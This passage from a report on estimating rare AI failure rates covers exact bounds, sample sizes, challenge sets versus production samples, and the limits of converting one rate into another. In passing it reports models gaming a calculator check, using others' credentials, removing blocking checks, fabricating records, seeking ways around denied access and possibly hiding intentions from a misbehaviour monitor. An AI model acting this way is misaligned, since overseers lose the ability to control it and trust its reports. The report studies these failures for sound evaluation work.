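|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 to 0 | −10 to 30 | 1.8 to 12.2 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 37 | 0.25 to 56 | 2.8 to 14.4 |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 25 | 1.1 to 47 | 3.1 to 13.7 |
| Wilson | 0 to 38 | 1.8 to 57 | 3.4 to 14.5 |

The last three methods nearly agree once there are seven failures, but when there are none, a Bayesian result depends heavily on the choice of prior. For a sample of 10,000 with no failures, a uniform prior gives a one-sided upper bound of 30 per 100,000, while the Jeffreys prior gives 19. Winkler and colleagues point out that both priors put half of their probability on rates above 50%, which is absurd for most rare events. They prefer a prior based on actual knowledge. In one of their examples, none of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new drug used in medical imaging. The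 rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, but a prior based on the older drug's known risk of 0.15% lowers it to 0.11%.

Using a prior is riskier for a new AI model, because a prior based on the previous model assumes that the new one probably fails about as often, which may be what the evaluator needs to check. For example, a prior based on GPT-5 would have lowered the estimated rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. An exact bound is easier to defend in a published safety claim because it doesn't depend on the choice of prior.

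A useful estimate takes a much larger sample than a first sighting. McGrath and Burke recommend choosing a margin of error relative to the rate itself, somewhere between 10% and 50% of it. A fixed margin of one percentage point would be useless for a rate of 0.007%. If *r* is the relative margin, the normal approximation gives a sample size of about 3.84/(*r*²*p*):

| Relative margin of error | Expected failures | Conversations needed at 7 per 100,000 |
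|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 220,000 |
| 20% | 96 | 1.4 million |
| 10% | 384 | 5.5 million |

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) similarly calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 per 100,000 with a standard error one tenth that size takes about 10 million runs. An evaluator can grade fewer cases by sampling more heavily where failures are likely and correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling.

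The last two rows of the table require more conversations than the assistant has in a month. Grading all 1,000,000 would give that month's rate exactly, but the total of 70 failures is partly luck. If the assistant and its users stayed the same, another month might bring 60 or 80. The exact interval for the underlying rate is 5.5 to 8.8 failures per 100,000 conversations.

### Comparing two models

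A developer who wants to know whether a new model fails less often than the old one has to allow for chance in both samples. The usual standard is 80% power at 5% two-sided significance. This means that if the assumed difference is real, the test will detect it 80% of the time, and if there is no difference, the test will wrongly report one 5% of the time. With separate samples of equal size, the number of cases needed per model is approximately

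*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Suppose a new version of the assistant halves both the natural rate and the challenge failure rate:

| | Natural rate | Challenge failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 7 per 100,000 | 20% |
| New version | 3.5 per 100,000 | 10% |
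| Cases needed per version | about 672,000 | about 200 |
| Expected failures, old and new | 47 and 24 | 40 and 20 |

The two tests need similar numbers of failures, but the random sample needs over 3,000 times as many cases to collect them. A person spending one minute on each conversation would need more than 22,000 hours to grade both random samples. With only 10,000 conversations per version, the failure rate would have to rise to nearly 100 per 100,000, about fourteen times the old rate, for the developer to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

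More common failures need smaller samples. By the same formula, about 30,000 tasks per model would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one OpenAI found between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used nearly twice that many.

Challenge sets can also be too small. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested whether agents that operate computers leak private information. It reports that with 117 cases per group, a true difference in leakage rates had to be at least 11.7 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 50 cases per group, the difference had to be at least 17.2 points. Such tests can still detect smaller differences, but they miss them more often.

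The developer needs fewer cases if both models get the same prompts. Only the prompts on which exactly one model fails then help show which model is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains in a study of systems that answer questions about videos. If these prompts make up a share *d* of the set, the developer needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² prompts in total. Suppose that among every 100 challenge prompts, both versions of the assistant fail on 8, only the old version fails on 12 and only the new one fails on 2. Then *d* is 14%, and about 110 prompts are enough instead of 200.

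A developer can use the same method with a random sample if both models answer the same past conversations in a deployment simulation. If four fifths of the new version's failures occurred in conversations where the old version also failed, the number of conversations needed would fall from 672,000 to about 314,000. Developers can't match real conversations with the two versions in this way, because each version receives different messages.

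Asking a model the same question several times also helps, but it can't make up for having too few questions. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one answer per question to ten would reduce the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Groups of related questions also give less precision than the same number of independent ones. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if all questions were independent. Reaching the precision implied by the simpler calculation would take about nine times as many questions. The same could happen in a challenge set whose 200 prompts are variations on 20 ideas.

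The challenge test can show how much a fix changes the natural rate only if the fix reduces both rates by the same proportion, for example by halving both. That requires the fix to work equally well on the challenge prompts and on the real conversations in which the assistant fails. If it halved failures on the sensitive subject but did nothing elsewhere, the month's failures would fall from 70 to 45. The natural rate would then be 4.5 per 100,000 instead of 3.5, and detecting this smaller change would take about 1.4 million conversations per version. If the fix worked only on the wording of the challenge prompts, the natural rate would stay at 7 per 100,000.

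From one model release to the next, the failure rate on challenging prompts and the failure rate in real use can change by very different factors. In the data from Williams and colleagues, the failure rate for hateful content on challenging prompts fell from 15.9% to 2.1% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, a factor of more than seven. In real use it fell from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000, a factor of about two.

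### Ruling out new kinds of failure

The rule of three applies to a failure that the evaluator has already defined and looked for in every case. An audit for unknown failures needs a stricter calculation, because a reviewer may not recognize a new pattern from a single example. Before examining GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that the model would show no new type of misalignment above a certain rate, which they called the detectable-incidence threshold. The threshold depends on four numbers:

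- The sample contained about 700,000 items from real use.
- The team assumed that its audit would find any new type that occurred at least 10 times in the sample.
- It allowed for up to 10 new types.
- It accepted a 5% chance that one or more types above the threshold would occur too rarely in the sample for the audit to be sure of finding them.

Dividing the 5% among 10 possible types leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is therefore the rate at which a type would have a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times in 700,000 items. That rate is 2.86 per 100,000, or 20 expected occurrences in 700,000 items. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new type, so under these assumptions the team could rule out any new type occurring at or above this rate.

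If the team had searched for one known failure and found none, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.43 per 100,000. Requiring 10 occurrences raises the bound to about 2.2, and allowing for 10 types raises it to 2.86. The audit can miss failures rarer than that. For example, the invented assistant's 20 failures outside the sensitive subject might all be of one new type, with a rate of 2 per 100,000. A sample of 700,000 would then contain 14 of them on average, but about 11% of such samples would contain fewer than the required 10.

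The weakest assumption is that the audit finds every type that occurs 10 times. The main evidence for it is a single case, calculator hacking. If the audit recognized only half of all occurrences and still needed to recognize 10, the threshold would double to about 5.7 per 100,000. If it could not recognize a type at all, for example because the model hid its intentions, a larger sample wouldn't help.

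### From a rate to a number of failures

With enough use, even a tiny failure rate produces many failures, because the expected number is the rate multiplied by the number of cases. Kim and colleagues compare systems that are 99.9% and 99.999% reliable. Over a million queries, the first would fail about 1,000 times and the second about 10 times. Yet a test of a few hundred questions could easily show no failures for either.

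| Failure rate | Expected in a sample of 10,000 | Expected in 1 million conversations | Expected in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 per 100,000 | 0.7 | 70 | 7,000 |
| 1 per 100,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |

At its present traffic, the invented assistant would produce a one-in-10-million failure about once every ten months. If its traffic grew to 100 million conversations a month, it would produce about ten a month, even if the model did not change.

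If a sample of *n* cases contains no failures, the upper bound on the expected number of failures in *N* future cases is 3*N*/*n*. A sample of 10,000 conversations with no failures is therefore compatible with up to 300 expected failures in the assistant's next million conversations. To lower that bound to one, the developer would need a sample of three million conversations with no failures. If even one failure would be unacceptable, random sampling alone can't provide enough evidence before release, so the evaluator has to extrapolate from other data or try to provoke the failure directly.

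## Building challenge strata and using them to find causes

The developer must design each stratum of the challenge set to test one suspected cause in order to learn from the invented assistant's 80 challenge failures why it fails. The source of the cases also matters, because each source leaves out some kinds of failure.

### Where challenge cases come from

Past failures in production are the most realistic source of test cases. They preserve the wording, mistakes and long histories of real conversations, which are hard to invent. But a failure becomes a test case only if someone noticed it. For example, OpenAI tests factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users reported an error, and users don't report errors that they believed. Past failures also come from past models, so they can't include a kind of misbehavior that first appears in the next model.

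Expert red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, can look for new failures before any user meets them. They adapt to the system's answers and can build up pressure over many turns. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced a benchmark of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, with a test derived from red-teaming exercises. The attacker in the new test changes its approach during the conversation (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). Red-teamers find what a determined adversary could achieve, but they may overlook failures that ordinary users run into by accident.

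A classifier, a model that sorts conversations automatically, can search far more traffic than people could read, but it looks for failures somebody has already described. OpenAI measured this weakness in the monitor it uses to rate AI misbehavior on its employees' coding tasks from 0 to 4. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4. The company removed each known type of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions and reran the monitor on examples of that type. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. Reviewers would therefore have missed most of these cases if the type had been new.

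Synthetic scenarios let a developer test situations that have not happened yet. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank uses simulated conversations to test its customer-service agents before customers use them. It reports that a batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and that the tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Tools that would change something, such as a customer's account, returned made-up responses, so the tests could not reveal problems caused by delays, stored data or real side effects.

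Auditor agents are AI agents that search for failures by trial and error. OpenAI lets them change a task or its surroundings and use the model's response to plan the next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and fabricating records to replace lost ones. This search can find combinations of circumstances that no person would think to try. However, if an agent revises a scenario fifty times until the model fails, the failure rate in the final version depends heavily on how long the agent searched.

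### Defining a stratum

A developer can get ideas about causes by sorting the failures it already has. OpenAI did this after finding that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4 on coding tasks, mostly in minor ways. It grouped the flagged cases by the user's situation and the model's harmful action, and after human review the groups covered 86.4% of the flags. GPT-5.5 did significantly worse in a few groups, where it treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what it could change in the code, or took action when the user had only asked a question. A developer could build a challenge stratum for each of these patterns, using new cases to check whether the pattern holds beyond the original failures.

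Each stratum should test only one suspected cause. If its cases are all long, sensitive and in French, the developer can't tell from a high failure rate which of these features matters. The developer also needs a written entry rule precise enough for two people to agree on which cases belong, such as "the conversation has at least 30 user messages before the request." The rule has to be written before anyone sees the model's answers, because otherwise the team may be tempted to drop cases that don't fit its theory.

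A challenge set with a loose entry rule can produce a false alarm. On OpenAI's challenge set for hateful content, the share of acceptable answers fell from 94.3% with GPT-5.4 to 86.8% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations. A separate stratum for translation requests would have made the cause obvious.

The developer should also record each case's source, its date and any model whose failure led to its selection. This record matters when comparing models, because a case chosen for one model's failure does not compare that model fairly with another.

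Finally, each case needs a *matched control*, a second case that differs only in the suspected cause. For example, a 20% failure rate on prompts about the sensitive subject does not by itself show that the subject causes the failures, because the assistant might fail just as often on equally awkward prompts about gardening.

OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it ran workplace tests of GPT-6 Astra and earlier models with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tell the agent when to ask the user for approval. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate of harmful outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Missing instructions were therefore a major cause of Sol's failures in these tests, but not of Astra's.

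### Separating topic from conversation length

In real use, the invented assistant fails about 250 times as often in sensitive conversations as in others. Suppose sensitive conversations also tend to be much longer. Either the subject or the length could be causing the failures, and the developer can't easily tell which from this traffic because it contains few short sensitive conversations.

To separate the two, the developer writes 100 new requests and puts each one into four conversations. Two are about the sensitive subject and two are about a neutral one. One conversation of each kind is short, and the other has 30 harmless messages before the request. The result is 400 conversations, or 200 matched pairs that differ only in subject. The developer can also pair the same conversations by length. The assistant answers each once and fails as follows:

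| | Short conversation | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral subject | 4 of 100 | 22 of 100 |
| Sensitive subject | 6 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

A comparison of long sensitive conversations with short neutral ones, the kinds that are common in real use, would give failure rates of 28% and 4%. The developer might conclude that the subject makes failures seven times as likely. The matched pairs lead to a different conclusion:

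| What differs within the pair | Both fail | Only the sensitive or long one fails | Only the neutral or short one fails | Neither fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 18 | 16 | 8 | 158 |
| Length | 7 | 43 | 3 | 147 |

Only the pairs with exactly one failure are informative, as in a comparison of two models on the same prompts. If the subject had no effect, its 24 such pairs would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 8 about 15% of the time. If length had no effect, a split as uneven as 43 to 3 would occur less than once in a billion tries. Length raises the failure rate from 5% to 25%. The subject raises it from 13% to 17%, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 9 percentage points, so the subject may have a modest effect or none. These calculations treat the 200 pairs as independent, although each request appears in two of them, so a more careful analysis would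 resample whole requests.

The developer now has a reason to work on long conversations instead of training the assistant on sensitive prompts. The experiment does not explain the whole 250-fold gap in real use, because most ordinary conversations contain no request like these. It also tests only one kind of long conversation. If the 30 earlier messages had repeated a request that the assistant kept refusing, the pairs would have measured the effect of persistence as well.

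### Several answers to each prompt

A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so each prompt has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the failure. With only one answer per prompt, the developer cannot tell whether the assistant's 80 failures came from 80 prompts on which it always fails or from 400 prompts on which it fails one time in five. Consistent failure on 80 prompts suggests that something specific about them causes it, while occasional failure across 400 suggests a general weakness.

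Five answers per prompt would distinguish these extremes. If 80 prompts always fail, each will produce five failures and the other 320 will produce none. If every prompt fails one time in five, about two thirds will produce at least one failure, but hardly any will produce five. Intermediate cases require more answers. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 10% has a 73% chance of producing no failures in three answers, but only a 0.5% chance in 50.

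In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) studied this problem with four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The prompts came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark based on risk categories in regulations and company policies. Each model first answered every prompt three times, roughly as in an ordinary benchmark, and later 100 times, both at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. Broadwater also collected 50 answers per prompt at one higher temperature and 20 at another. Another model graded the answers, counting an answer as a failure if it contained harmful content, was incoherent, or responded to a harmful request without explicitly refusing it.

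After three answers each, 81.7% of the prompt-model combinations had produced no failure. A few combinations accounted for most of the failures, and several failed all three times. With more answers, many prompts that had looked safe failed occasionally. Broadwater found that, for most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilized only after about 20 to 50 answers.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) gives a fuller account of the study. It compares two of the models, Gemma and GPT-OSS, on 90 prompts, with 100 answers to each. (The other paper gives the number of prompts as about 225.) On the three-answer benchmark, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS 0.989. With 100 answers per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%.

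Broadwater presents this contrast as evidence that benchmarks with few answers hide differences between models, but extra answers to the same prompts should make an average failure rate more precise without systematically raising it. The benchmark gave half credit for answers that neither refused nor gave direct harmful help. By that rule, Gemma's 100 answers per prompt would have earned an average score of about 0.88, far below 0.978, so the two measurements probably differed in more than the number of answers. The study is stronger evidence that failures concentrate in a few prompts and that other prompts produce failures only occasionally. Broadwater also cautions that repeated answers may not be fully independent, in which case the estimates are less certain than they appear.

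Repeated sampling can also produce alarming figures if the evaluator counts a prompt as failed whenever any answer fails. A prompt that fails only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test in which models answered 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without any special attack. Depending on the grader, 100%, 80% or 50% of the requests had at least one answer graded as successful, though some of those answers were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request. These figures are shares of requests, not the chance that a single answer is harmful. Evaluators who report such results should give the number of attempts and preferably the average elicitation probability, which also helps forecast rarer failures.

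### Cases chosen because an earlier model failed

A challenge set loses its value when models stop failing on it. By August 2025, OpenAI's models were giving acceptable answers to nearly every prompt in the company's standard test for disallowed content. The test had become *saturated*, meaning that its scores were too close to perfect to show whether one model was safer than another. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI created a harder set, the *Production Benchmarks*, to measure further progress. Both tests cover several languages, but most cases in the new one are multi-turn conversations.

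The phrase "representative of production data" in that 2025 description could be mistaken for a claim that the conversations are a random sample. OpenAI later described them more precisely as representative of *challenging* examples from production, built around cases that its models did not yet handle well. It was still using the benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, although parts of them had become saturated in turn. For example, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had perfect scores on extremism.

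Choosing cases on which existing models fail keeps a test difficult, but it can also make a new model look safer than it is. Part of this effect comes from chance. Suppose a developer has 10,000 candidate prompts, and both its old and new models have a 10% chance of failing on each. The old model answers every prompt once and fails on about 1,000, which become the challenge set. The new model then fails on about 100 of these. The failure rate seems to have dropped from 100% to 10%, although the models are equally safe. Running the old model on the challenge set again would reveal the mistake, because it too would fail on only about 100 prompts.

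New answers from the old model don't help when each model has its own lasting weaknesses. Suppose instead that each model always fails on 1,000 of the 10,000 candidates and never on the rest, and that 500 of these prompts defeat both models. The comparison then depends on how the developer chooses the cases:

| Cases in the challenge set | Old model fails | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 candidates | 10% | 10% |
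| The 1,000 on which the old model failed | 100% | 50% |
| The 1,000 on which the new model failed | 50% | 100% |
| The 1,500 on which either model failed | 67% | 67% |

If the developer builds the test only from the old model's failures, the new model seems twice as safe because the test leaves out its 500 new weaknesses.

The same problem affects OpenAI's tests on conversations in which users reported factual errors. OpenAI measures whether a new model repeats the reported error, which favors the new model because an earlier model made all the reported errors. It also measures whether the new model makes any factual error. This is fairer, but the conversations are still ones that an earlier model got wrong.

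The simplest remedy is to write new cases under the same entry rule and include them without first checking how either model responds. Many will be too easy, so finding each failure takes more prompts. A developer can keep the test difficult by selecting failures from several models, including the new one, as in the last row of the table.

An unrelated model can also select the cases, but it is hard to guarantee that a model is unrelated. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined language-understanding tests made harder by removing examples that were easy for a selecting model. Tested models built on the same pretrained model as the selecting model never rose in rank and sometimes fell. On the hardest versions of two of the tests, all the models scored between 35% and 45%, close enough that a few answers could change their order.

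Held-out strata, which the developer never uses in training, address the separate risk that a new model has just learned the test. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. It also built some tests after Astra's training ended. In one of these, an agent encounters a warning or a denied request for access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Building a test after training means the model can't have trained on it directly, but held-out cases can still favor the new model if they target older models' weaknesses, as the jailbreak prompts did.

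### When finding failures makes a system safer

Developers look for the causes of failures so that they can remove them, and they may measure progress by the number of failures they find and fix. Software engineers have long argued over whether finding and fixing as many failures as possible is a good way to make a program reliable. Frankl and colleagues compared debug testing, which looks for failures, with operational testing, which imitates real use. They asked how often a program would still fail after testers had fixed every failure they found.

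Their model divides a program's failures into *failure regions*, groups of inputs that a single fix would remove. Each region has a failure rate *q*, the chance that an input in real use falls within it, and a detection rate *d*, the chance that a single test does. After *T* tests, the expected probability of failure in use is

*q*₁(1 − *d*₁)ᵀ + *q*₂(1 − *d*₂)ᵀ + … + *q*ₘ(1 − *d*ₘ)ᵀ

In operational testing, *d* equals *q* for every region. Debug testers try to make *d* much larger than *q*. When there is only one small region, debug testing is better if it raises the chance of detection per test by a larger factor than it raises the cost per test. Suppose a failure occurs in 5 of every 100,000 conversations and in 20% of the prompts written to provoke it. On average, one such prompt produces as many failures as about 4,000 random conversations.

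When there are several regions, testers may keep fixing failures that hardly matter in use, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare." Suppose the invented assistant's developer finds and fixes 50 patterns that each occur once in 100 million conversations. The natural rate would fall from 7 to 6.95 per 100,000. Fixing one pattern that caused all 50 failures on the sensitive subject would lower it to 2 per 100,000.

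Frankl and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that has one large failure region, with a rate of 1%, and five small ones, at 0.1% each. The total failure rate is 1.5% and the target is 1% or less, so the testers must remove either the large region or all five small ones. They run six tests. The debug testers aim one test at each region, but have only a 1% chance of hitting the large one.

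| Testing method | Chance of finding any failure | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Debug, 100% chance of hitting each small region | 100% | 100% |
| Debug, 70% chance | 99.8% | 17.6% |
| Debug, 50% chance | 96.9% | 4.1% |

The debug testers have a 50% chance of hitting each small region, so they almost always find something to fix, but they are less likely than the operational testers to reach the target. The example is artificial, but it shows why the number of failures found is a poor measure of progress.

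Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, added that testers don't know in advance which faults a given program contains, so a method that works well on average may do badly on that program. In one hypothetical comparison, programs have an average failure rate of 1% after testing with method A and 1.5% after testing with method B. But 4% of programs tested with A still have a failure rate above 2.5%, compared with fewer than 0.1% of those tested with B. A developer with a strict safety limit might therefore prefer B. From their models, they concluded that the case for operational testing was stronger than earlier studies had suggested.

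Operational testing hardly ever encounters extremely rare failures. For these, Frankl and colleagues considered debug testing the only method with some hope of improving the program further, though it could not show how reliable the program had become. They also noted that testers could apply the analysis separately to each level of failure severity. A rare failure that could cause great harm can therefore deserve its own challenge stratum when developers test an AI system, even if fixing it would barely change the overall natural rate.

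Both papers assume that a fix removes one failure region and creates no new failures. This assumption is especially doubtful for AI, because training a language model can change its behavior in many places at once. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, the main GPT-5 chat model handled requests for illicit help significantly better than GPT-4o, but did significantly worse on threatening hate and sexually exploitative content. A developer who trains a model to fix one failure therefore has to test the model on the other strata again, and needs a new random sample to find out whether the natural rate has fallen.

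## Why a challenge failure rate is not a natural rate

Random samples large enough to measure a rare failure are expensive, so a developer with a finished challenge set may want to estimate the natural rate from it. That would require knowing how much of real use resembles the challenge prompts and whether the model behaves the same way in a test as it does with users, and challenge results don't provide either.

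### One score fits many natural rates

Suppose a share *w* of the invented assistant's conversations is as difficult as its challenge prompts, so that the assistant fails in 20% of them. Write *g* for its failure rate in all other conversations. Then

natural rate = 0.2*w* + (1 − *w*)*g*

The challenge set gives the developer the 0.2 but neither *w* nor *g*. Depending on *w*, the difficult conversations alone could produce almost no failures or thousands:

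| Share of conversations as difficult as the prompts | Failures they cause in 1,000,000 conversations | Contribution to the natural rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.02 per 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 2 per 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 20 per 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 200 per 100,000 |

Every row is consistent with the same 20% score, and any failures in the other conversations would be additional. The same model could belong in different rows depending on the product. A homework helper and a companionship app built on it might get identical challenge results, but their users would raise difficult subjects at very different rates.

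A developer who already knows the natural rate can calculate an upper limit on *w*. At 7 failures per 100,000 conversations, the month's 1,000,000 conversations include 70 failures. No more than 350 of those conversations can have been as difficult as the challenge prompts, because 20% of 350 is 70. But the developer can't use this calculation to find the natural rate, because it requires that rate as an input.

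### Pooling the two sets

Suppose the developer has also read 10,000 random conversations and found one failure. Adding the 80 failures in 400 challenge prompts gives 81 failures in 10,400 cases, or 0.78%. This combined rate is about 111 times the assistant's natural rate and about one twenty-sixth of its challenge failure rate.

The pooled figure would be correct if one conversation in 26 were as difficult as a challenge prompt. The only source of that proportion is the developer's decision to write 400 prompts and read 10,000 conversations. With other set sizes, the same assistant gets a different score:

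| Challenge prompts | Random conversations | Failures | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10,000 | 80 + 1 | 0.78% |
| 4,000 | 10,000 | 800 + 1 | 5.7% |
| 400 | 100,000 | 80 + 7 | 0.087% |

A confidence interval doesn't reveal the mistake. For 81 failures in 10,400 cases, the 95% interval is about 0.6% to 1.0%, which is narrow but excludes both the natural rate and the challenge failure rate.

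Pooling the two sets can reverse a comparison between two versions. Suppose the developer expands the challenge set to 800 prompts before testing a new version. The new version fails on 120 of them (15%) and in none of 10,000 random conversations. It did better than the old version on both sets, but its pooled rate is 1.1%, up from 0.78%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An evaluator can combine difficult and ordinary cases correctly only by weighting each case according to its known probability of selection.

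### Challenge results and real rates for the same model

OpenAI has published both kinds of result for the same models and categories. Its challenging prompts are real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues list the failure rates on these prompts next to the rates in ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.4 they were:

| Category | Failure rate on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies | First rate divided by second |
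|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No single factor converts challenge failure rates into real-use rates for every category. If one did, the numbers in the last column would be roughly equal. GPT-5.4 failed on the violence challenge prompts two and a half times as often as on the sexual content prompts, but in real use it produced disallowed sexual content eight times as often as disallowed violence. It had no failures on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but it gave users disallowed help of that kind about once in every 8,800 replies.

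Categories with higher challenge failure rates tend to have higher natural rates too, but the relationship is too loose to calculate one rate from the other. Ranking the nine categories by each rate gives a rank correlation of about 0.78, where 1 would mean the same order.

Within a single category, the real rate can also change while the challenge rate stays the same. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both failed on 9.1% of the violence prompts, but their rates in real use were 7.7 and 11.4 per 100,000. On extremism, the real rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 2.0, 0.8 and then 4.6 with the three later models. The challenge test was saturated in this category, so it could not have shown any of these changes. Chance explains some of the differences in real rates, because the numbers of failures are small.

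### Converting scores with past data

A developer with several released models can try to learn the conversion from experience. Williams and colleagues did this separately for each category. They wrote *x* for the challenge failure rate and *q* for the natural rate, and assumed that

log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*

The two rates are proportional if *α* is 1, and the natural rate does not depend on the challenge result if *α* is 0. The team chose the *α* and *β* that best matched GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used GPT-5.4's challenge result to predict its natural rate. Because zero has no logarithm, they added half a failure to every count, as in the Jeffreys method.

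For violence, the three earlier models failed on 9.1%, 14.5% and 9.1% of the challenge prompts, and their natural rates were 7.7, 11.3 and 11.4 per 100,000. These figures give an *α* of about 0.4, so doubling the challenge failure rate would raise the natural rate by about a third. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the prompts, from which the formula predicts a natural rate of 12.1 per 100,000, compared with the observed rate of 13.7.

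In other categories the formula makes little sense. For sexual content, *α* is about −1, because the earlier models with more challenge failures happened to have fewer failures in real use. GPT-5.4 failed on more of the challenge prompts than GPT-5.2, so the formula predicted that the real rate would fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000, but it rose to 110.2. With only three models to fit two unknowns, a little noise can reverse the sign of the slope.

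The next table compares the converted rates with those from deployment simulation and from assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would not change. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Converted from challenge results | GPT-5.2's rate | Simulation | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 47.6 | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 12.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 53.9 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
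| Hate | 18.6 | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 6.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 23.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Simulation was closer to the real rate than the converted rate was in six of the nine categories. The conversion did worst in the two categories where GPT-5.4 had no challenge failures. Its predictions were about 16 times too low for non-violent wrongdoing and at least 30 times too low for extremism. In the other seven categories it was within a factor of about two, but much of that accuracy came from the earlier models' real rates, which the formula uses. Predicting that GPT-5.4 would have the same real rate as GPT-5.2 was closer than the conversion in five of the nine categories, so the challenge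 results added little to what OpenAI already knew from its traffic.

Williams and colleagues tested whether simulation's advantage over the converted rates could be due to chance. If the two methods were equally good, each category's difference in score would be equally likely to favor either one. The nine differences can have 512 combinations of plus and minus signs. In 24 of the 512, the average difference favors simulation by at least as much as the observed average, which gives *p* = 0.047.

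This p-value is below the usual 5% threshold, but the paper does not present the result as confirmatory. A confirmatory test requires researchers to fix the whole analysis before they see the outcomes, and the team found an error in its converted rates after seeing GPT-5.4's real rates. Before the correction, *p* was 0.006 for the predictions registered in April. The correction improved the challenge prompts' result, so it doesn't suggest that the team favored its own method. But once researchers can revise an analysis after seeing the results, the 5% threshold no longer guarantees a 5% risk of a false positive. The advantage also comes from few cases, with sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism accounting for about 97% of it.

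### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

Predicting only the direction of change is easier, and needs no formula. If a new model fails on more challenge prompts than the last one, the developer expects more failures in real use. Williams and colleagues checked this for nine categories and three successive model changes, 27 cases in all:

| Cases | Challenging prompts correct | Simulation correct |
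|---|---|---|
| All | 16 of 27 | 20 of 27 |
| Real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 7 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

The challenging prompts did little better than guessing, which would get about half of these right. Three of their errors were the extremism comparisons, where both models had perfect scores, so the test predicted no change. Without those ties, the prompts were right on 7 of 10 large changes and simulation on 9 of 10.

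In five of the 13 large changes, exactly one method was right, and each time it was simulation. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split this one-sided would occur about 6% of the time. The data favor simulation, but 13 cases from one family of models can't establish how large its advantage is.

### Tests that models recognize

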